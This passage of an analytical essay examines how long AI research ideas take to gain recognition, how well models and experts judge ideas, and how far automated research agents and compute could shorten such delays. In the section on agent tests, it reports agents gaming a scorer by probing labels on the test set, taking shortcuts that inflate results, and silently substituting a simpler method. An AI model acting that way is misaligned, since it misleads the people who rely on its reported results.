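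Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest modelling how citations change over time. That would need many examples of papers that took off late. A model can learn about ten-year delays only from papers at least ten years old, which were published when the field had far fewer researchers and much less compute than today.

A reward based on citations or acceptance also reproduces the fashions of its period. A model trained on NIPS decisions from around 2000 would have learned to give neural network papers lower scores. Using it to judge papers would have made the neglect of neural networks more uniform, and reviewers would have spent less effort on it.

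*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the proposals of AI agents with the research that human communities went on to publish. The agents used much of the same literature as a community and pursued many of the same directions, but seldom arrived at the same concrete approaches. Proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker, which is evidence against the hope that models are already producing good ideas that people have overlooked. But a comparison with published research cannot show the value of an idea that people have not yet learned to appreciate.

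*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) has eight models choose between possible next steps for a piece of research, rather than relying on citations. The models often firmly preferred a direction other than the one the original paper's authors recommended. Nobody has yet shown which choice was better.

### Predicting which idea will work

Experimental results measure an idea's value more directly than citations do. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results and had judges predict which method had won on most benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers from before June 2024. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer method.

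The system was right 77% of the time. General models without the extra training scored about 50% under the same strict rule about swapping the order, so they may have had a little skill.

For 45 pairs about language models, Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic. The majority vote of the five was right on 48.9% of pairs, no better than chance, while the system was right on 64.4%. The best researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, reached 60%. The system got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, but luck alone moves each count by about three, so the comparison is too small to establish that the system is better. It does suggest that the experts found the task very hard.

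Each label records which of two methods won at the scale its paper tested, and that paper usually proposed one of them. A method that loses at small scale but wins at large scale, as the speech Transformer seemed likely to do, would be wrongly labelled the loser if the paper tested only small scale. Predicting these labels more accurately would save experiments but wouldn't help anyone find the ideas that small experiments miss.

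*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement during the research itself. A model proposed experiments on one of eight problems, a separate AI agent wrote the code, and the model used the results to choose the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much compute the model and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best expert on each task needed about 2.3 times as much compute as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

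At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, so the human baseline rests on very few people. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. Their result is good evidence that models can learn to choose experiments when results come within hours, but very weak evidence about ideas whose value takes ten years to become clear.

### How later knowledge leaks into a test

A fair test gives the judge only what people knew at the time. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stored the evidence available up to a cutoff date on a computer with no network connection, and had models predict later citations, conference awards, researchers' next topics and benchmark scores. Letting a model explore the stored files usually helped, though the gain varied by task. *PreScience* (2026) applies a similar rule to 98,000 recent AI papers, and its tasks include recovering later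 advances from the work that preceded them.

Cutting off the network does not remove what a model learned in training. Suppose a model remembers the outcome of a share $m$ of the pairs and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = m + \frac{1-m}{2} = \frac{1+m}{2}.$$

A model with no judgement at all would score 64% if it remembered 28% of the outcomes.

Checks for this kind of memory are often too small. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tested each of five models on ten papers published after that model's cutoff and found no reliable recall. But a model that remembered a quarter of all papers would still recall none of ten random ones about 6% of the time. The paper lists leftover memory as a limitation.

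*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues that its results are unlikely to come mainly from memory, because the model would have to recall how two methods ranked on one particular benchmark. That is reasonable for obscure methods but not for famous ones. The paper's stronger evidence is that a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, whose training text ends in December 2023, did about as well as GPT-5 or better on results from 2024 onwards.

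Leakage is much worse for the historical cases that matter most here. Any current model has been trained on text about the success of Transformers and diffusion models, so it would favour a 2015 idea that resembles them even without being shown a later paper. Hiding the names would not help much. A test on ideas from 2015 needs a model trained only on earlier text, and that model would have far less training data than current models.

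### Promising ideas that stayed unimportant

Histories of delayed recognition include only ideas that eventually succeeded. To know whether judges can identify valuable ideas early, we also need to look at ideas that seemed just as promising and failed. Capsule networks are a good example. Hinton and his colleagues at Google proposed them in 2017 because convolutional networks detect features such as edges well but are poor at representing how the parts of an object fit together. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs represent several properties of a feature, such as its size and position. Dynamic routing then determines which capsules in the next layer receive those outputs.

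Commentators called capsule networks potentially revolutionary, and the idea inspired a series of studies. According to Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, they needed more computation, were sensitive to their starting settings and had no pretrained models to build on. They also offered no performance advantage that would have justified the trouble.

Hooker's explanation is that capsule networks suit GPUs badly. The plain explanation is that they work less well. Both predict slow training, few large experiments, few users and no record-breaking results, so the historical record cannot decide between them. Training time can separate them. Let $F$ be the number of operations a network needs to reach a given error and $S$ the number of operations per second that the chip sustains on it. Then

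$$t = \frac{F}{S}.$$

Capsule networks were held back by a low $S$ in Hooker's explanation and by a high $F$ in the plain one. A fair experiment would tune capsule and convolutional networks equally hard and count operations instead of hours, at several sizes. If capsule networks needed no more operations than convolutional ones, hardware held them back. If they needed many more at every size, better chips would not have made them competitive. Air Street Press says that routing adds computation, which suggests a high $F$, but it gives no measurements.

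The newsletter lists four other software ideas that drew enthusiasm and then disappointed, including federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on separate devices, and neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks. Capsule networks bring the total to five, the same as the number of successes described above. The equal counts don't measure how often ideas succeed, because people chose both lists after they knew the outcomes.

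The proportion of promising ideas that fail matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a reviewer or model to judge ideas. Suppose that one idea in 100 is valuable, and that the judge approves 80% of the valuable ideas and 20% of the rest. Out of 10,000 ideas, it would approve 80 valuable ones and 1,980 others, so about 96% of the ideas it approved would be failures like capsule networks. It would still cut the number of ideas to test for each success from 100 to about 26. If compute prices halve every 2.5 years, a lab with a fixed budget could then afford the search almost five years earlier. However, the lab would never test 20 of the 100 valuable ideas.

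The 2014 impact question comes closest to providing a count of cases that weren't chosen in hindsight, because reviewers answered it for every paper before anyone knew the outcome. Following up every paper they marked as potentially major would show how many fell short, at least in citations.

### Lack of time or lack of evidence

Judges may fail because the evidence does not exist yet, or because they lack the time to use what is available. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study spent about nine minutes on each judgement. In 2014 most reviewers had four papers to assess, and those who missed the deadline wrote shorter reviews and felt slightly less confident. A trained model predicted results from the same descriptions with 77% accuracy, so the text contained some evidence that hurried readers might have used.

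Other evidence suggests that reviewers' lack of time is only part of the problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues report a parallel survey of people who had submitted papers in 2021. When co-authors ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed about a third of the time, even though they had spent far longer on those papers than any reviewer. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what people value, so it does not prove that the evidence needed to judge the papers was missing.

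Experiments could separate these explanations by varying one thing at a time.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Judges limited to the knowledge of the time pick out ideas that the field adopted ten years later | Neglect: the value was visible |
| Judges predict well over two years but no better than chance over ten | Missing advances |
| Accuracy rises when judges get days with each idea instead of minutes | Lack of time |
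| More time does not help, but seeing the result of a small experiment does | Lack of evidence that cheap tests could supply |
| Neither time nor small experiments help | Missing advances, or gains that appear only at large scale |

Automated research could help most if the third or fourth result were true, since agents can read for as long as necessary and run small tests easily. If the last result were true, most of the delay that Patel attributes to slow verification would remain.

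Such a study is feasible. It would need about 200 pairs of ideas to distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses, more than four times as many as Wen and colleagues gave their experts. At ten hours per pair, that is 2,000 hours of expert work, or roughly one person's working year. Finding experts who don't already know how the ideas of 2015 turned out would be harder.

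## How much of a delay automated research could remove

Good judgement only helps researchers choose which idea to test next. The idea still has to wait for a proper test, enough compute, any complementary advance it needs, and adoption. AI agents could shorten some of these waits much more than others, so the time they save depends on how much of a delay comes from each.

### Four waits in a ten-year delay

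Suppose an idea takes ten years to gain recognition. It spends three years waiting for a proper test, three for compute, two for a complementary advance and two for adoption. If agents make every stage except compute ten times faster, the delay falls to

$$\frac{3}{10} + 3 + \frac{2}{10} + \frac{2}{10} = 3.7 \text{ years}.$$

More generally, a delay of $T$ years that includes $T_c$ years of waiting for compute shrinks to

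$$T_c + \frac{T - T_c}{s}$$

when everything else goes $s$ times faster. Agents a thousand times faster would still leave just over three years. Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

These figures are invented, and changing them changes the answer a great deal.

| Test (years) | Compute | Advance | Adoption | What goes ten times faster | Years left |
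|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Everything but compute | 3.7 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Everything but compute | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Everything but compute | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Testing and adoption, because the missing advance is a chip | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Testing and the advance, because people adopt at their usual pace | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Testing only | 7.3 |

Whether agents can shorten the wait for a complementary advance depends on what the advance is. Diffusion models needed a simpler loss and a better-suited network, and agents that run experiments could have looked for both. Neural networks for vision needed cheap parallel chips, which agents could not have supplied. Agents can help build some datasets by labelling pictures, but they cannot speed up the laboratory measurements that other datasets require.

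Real delays differ as widely as the invented ones. Diffusion models took five years to produce a convincing result and two more to be adopted, and suitable graphics cards were on sale throughout. If agents had done all of that work ten times faster, the seven years would have become 0.7. Mixture of experts took 26 years to produce a convincing result, mostly because hardware and data were missing, and seven more to be widely adopted. A tenfold speedup of only the last seven years would have left almost 27 of the 33 years.

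Agents can also shorten the wait for compute a little by finding ways to reduce the compute a method needs. If compute prices halve every 2.5 years and a lab's budget stays fixed, the lab can afford about 2.3 times as much compute after three years, so cutting a method's compute by a factor of 2.3 could remove a three-year wait. For a fashionable method whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, removing the same wait would take about a 69-fold cut. Efficiency work therefore shortens the wait more for neglected ideas, provided that their advantage still shows at the smaller scale.

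The stages of a delay often depend on each other, so they can't simply be added up. A good idea tested before there is enough compute may perform worse than competing methods, as neural networks often did in early tests. Faster testing would then produce the same misleading result sooner.

Ten times as many agents would also make research less than ten times faster, because some would repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this in its economic model of AI research with a parameter $\lambda$, where multiplying research effort by $n$ multiplies the rate of progress by $n^{\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, ten times the effort would make research about 3.2 times faster, and the ten-year delay would fall to 5.2 years instead of 3.7.

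### What research agents have done in tests

Four studies from 2026 tested research agents in different ways. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took the code of five conference papers, removed the method each paper had introduced, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained (*ResearchGym*). Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce a hidden results figure by rerunning the experiment behind it (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

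| Study | Who or what scored the work | Fixed metric? | Time for feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (Anthropic) | An automatic score on held-out data | Yes | Under 2 hours for each training run | Agents scored 0.97, two researchers 0.23 |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | Each paper's own evaluation script | Yes | Up to 24 hours for a whole attempt | Agent beat the older methods in 1 of 15 attempts |
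| Falck and colleagues | An AI judge with a scoring guide for each task | No | 60 minutes for a whole attempt | Faraday beat two leading general models on 73% of machine learning tasks and 60% of tasks from other sciences |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The authors of the unpublished papers | No | Six days for a whole paper | The authors rejected both papers |

Anthropic's agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model supplies. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered,

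$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P$ is the performance of the trained model, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is that of its weak teacher, and $P_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for 800 hours between them, at a total cost of about 18,000 dollars, and reached 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

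That comparison favours the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them practise on the test set. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. Their best method carried over to separate mathematics and coding data. But when the team tried another top method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

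The agent in ResearchGym, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, was much less reliable. It completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks and stopped improving after roughly nine hours. Yet its one successful attempt also beat the method introduced in the original paper, which a leading conference had selected as a spotlight. Agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly erratic.

A fixed metric makes unreliability much less costly, because whoever runs the agent can keep the best attempt and discard the rest. If every attempt had a 1 in 15 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 45 attempts would be

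$$1 - \left(\tfrac{14}{15}\right)^{45} \approx 0.96.$$

At 10 to 20 dollars in model fees per attempt, that would cost less than 1,000 dollars. However, the only success was on one of the five tasks, so the chance of success on the other four may be close to zero.

Without a fixed metric, somebody has to judge whether a result is any good, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model credit. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. It also proposed hypotheses close to those the human researchers had started with, but dropped them after tests on small datasets that it had picked by hand or made up. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who worked on one of the original papers, called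 it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no such signal could work.

Both runs used less than half of the credit. The agents checked their drafts with an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still limited because it covers only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

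Recognition can also be delayed when a sound hypothesis is dropped after a weak test. Suppose a small test detects a good idea's advantage 30% of the time. If agents test 100 good ideas once each and drop those that show no advantage, they will discard about 70. If other agents consult these negative results before choosing their next experiment, those 70 ideas may be recognised later than if nobody had tested them.

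Of the four studies, the one on Faraday comes closest to rerunning old methods. Its 310 tasks come from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026, and most experiments had to be scaled down to fit an hour on one-seventh of a GPU. Faraday has 27 billion parameters and directs the much larger GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on the judge's scores, and report that it was more likely than the general models to build the mechanism a paper describes and less likely to take shortcuts that made its results look better. They also checked the judge against 117 rankings by 20 researchers. But they chose well-known papers to make the rating easier, so the study shows that Faraday can reproduce claims the field already accepts. Judging an obscure method is harder, because nobody knows what the results should look like.

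### The case for a large saving

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells AI systems, but he bases his estimate on public evidence. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another test, where models try to make a small training program run faster, Claude models sped it up 2.9-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

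Clark argues that AI mostly advances through engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. He names the Transformer and mixture of experts as rare exceptions, and he doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas.

This concession matters less for old ideas than for new ones, because old ideas have already been invented and often need engineering instead. Lotfi and colleagues point out that established methods have tuning and software that neglected ones lack, and agents could now supply much of this cheaply.

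However, most of Clark's evidence comes from tasks with quick automatic scores. On a harder task, improving a small language model through further training, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for human researchers' versions.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, made the stronger claim in 2025 that fully automated AI research could speed up software progress even if the number of chips stayed the same. Their argument depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

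### Whether compute for experiments would hold agents back

Economists approach this by asking how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is the labour of people or AI agents, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments and running them at a smaller size. When it is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping because there are too few experiments to learn from.

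Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$, which measures how easily labour and compute replace each other, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Counting compute in raw operations gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means labour replaces compute easily. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all. The results differ because the price of an operation fell while leading models grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive.

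The saving depends heavily on the choice between them. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and agents multiply labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. Research effort then rises about 4.6-fold with $\sigma = 2.58$, but only 8% with $\sigma = 0.1$. In the second case, adding more agents would raise it almost no further. If the three other waits in the ten-year delay shortened by the same factors, 4.5 years would remain in the first case and 9.5 in the second.

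Both estimates are uncertain, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about this ratio.

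The number of useful experiments also depends on how well researchers can predict large results from small ones. Whitfill and Wu write it as

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}},$$

where $x$ is 1 if only full-size experiments are informative and 1,000 if experiments a thousandth of the size are just as good. A constant $x$ doesn't affect their conclusions, but if agents became better than people at extrapolating from small runs, $x$ would rise and the shortage would ease. Ideas with scale-dependent gains, such as the Transformer, have a much lower $x$ than most changes, so a shortage of compute for experiments would delay them most.

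Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of such a gain. Let $A$ be the quality of the available algorithms and $T$ the compute spent on training, and suppose that a model's capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\,T.$$

If compute $T$ is 10, raising algorithm quality $A$ from 10 to 100 leaves capability at 100. If $T$ is 100, the same improvement raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. An agent that discovered the better algorithm when compute was 10 would see no gain and might discard it.

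Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strongly AI progress currently feeds back into AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. Since

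$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

each point was worth about 9%, even if the engineers' estimate is right, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. They add that the effect appears to be growing.

The tenfold speed-up in the ten-year example is therefore well beyond anything measured so far. Making the stages other than compute four times faster would shorten the ten years to 4.75. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, surveyed technical workers who reported productivity gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would leave 6.5 to 8 years. These gains are self-reported, and a whole research programme usually speeds up less than the people in it.

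The gains will probably also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing architectures. Residual connections, the Transformer and mixture of experts were all changes to architecture, so agents may do less to shorten recognition lags for ideas like these. Uneven gains also limit the total saving. If a system has two necessary parts that cost the same to run, and agents make one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 45%.

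### Whether there is already enough compute to test neglected ideas

The dispute about compute mostly concerns research on the largest models. Testing old ideas at modest size costs much less. Suppose agents picked 10,000 published methods that the field never adopted and gave each of them 30 training runs of $10^{19}$ FLOP. Each run would use about twenty times as much compute as AlexNet's training. The whole programme would need

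$$10^4 \times 30 \times 10^{19} = 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

about ten times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second. If each chip sustained a third of that, 1,000 of them would finish in about three and a half months. At an assumed rental price of 3 dollars an hour, the chips would cost about 7.5 million dollars.

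The agents could cost more than the chips. ResearchGym's agent used 10 to 20 dollars in model fees per attempt, so 10,000 attempts would cost at most 200,000 dollars, but the agent usually failed. At the 3,000 dollars that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each paper, the fees would be 30 million dollars. If each method needed as much work as Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem, they would be 180 million dollars. In the programme described here, careful work on each idea is therefore scarcer than compute.

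Testing every method once at large scale would use over 400 times as much compute as training GPT-3 did, if each run used $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the training budget that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of 2023. Testing only the best 100 methods at that scale would use less than half as much compute as the small runs did, but it would miss any idea that looks weak in small runs. Agents could reduce that risk by choosing methods for how quickly they improve with scale as well as for their scores.

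Today's compute is enough to search for ideas like diffusion, which worked on a few graphics cards, but not for every idea like mixture of experts. Whoever owns the chips would also have to give up other uses of them to run the search. The companies with the most compute already use most of it for their own experiments, and agents now compete for the rest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

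The search would also have to test the methods as their inventors designed them. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had agents attempt four machine learning papers with little human help, and three attempts failed. In one, the coding agent was supposed to use a specialised method for planning ahead in a simulated world, but when training ran too slowly, it switched to a simpler, more common method. A large search would record this as a failure of the original method, even though that method had not been tested.

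### Whether agents would remove fashion or copy it

An AI agent has no career to risk by working on an unfashionable method. But language models are trained on what researchers have written, so they may pick up the same beliefs about what works.

Trehan and Chopra's agents favoured familiar options even in routine choices. They used popular software libraries and standard datasets when the instructions asked for something else, and went back to outdated versions after errors. Giving the agents the relevant documentation just before they ran the code only partly solved the problem. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Trehan and Chopra also cite two mathematicians who found GPT-5 Pro too confident in existing methods. The mathematicians were not surprised, because published papers seldom explain why the obvious approach fails.

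Wen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem directly. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and tracked how widely the agents spread out, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents in nine different families give about 3.2 bits, and nine agents in the same family give zero. When the agents chose for themselves, they soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Asking Claude to write a long list of specific ideas in advance did not help, because the list was also heavily skewed towards self-training and similar methods.

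It was easy to stop the agents from copying fashionable research, so automated research can probably avoid doing so. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, as one would hope from a search for neglected ideas. Agents could also rescue methods that an automated search based only on scores would abandon. If a method's error signals grow out of control, an agent can find the cause in the training records, change the settings and try again. Many early experiments with deep networks needed this kind of repair.

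Still, people supplied the starting directions, so the search could not move far from what they thought worth trying. Drawing old papers at random would avoid that limit but waste more compute on bad ideas, and the experiment does not show how agents would cope with a list made up mostly of failures.

The metric can also bias an agent towards fashionable methods. An agent that keeps whatever scores highest on today's benchmarks will favour methods that already suit them, much as researchers favoured SVMs while datasets were small. Falck and colleagues similarly object that agents improving a fixed score produce innovations that seldom transfer to other problems, citing Stanley and Lehman on stepping stones. Faraday's judge avoids a fixed score but introduces a different preference by rewarding faithful copies of published work.

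Some of the old obstacles return when a method is adopted. Wen and colleagues note that a production system has to meet requirements that their score did not measure, such as running efficiently on the available hardware and fitting the existing software. A neglected method could pass every small test and still go unused until engineers rebuild their systems around it.
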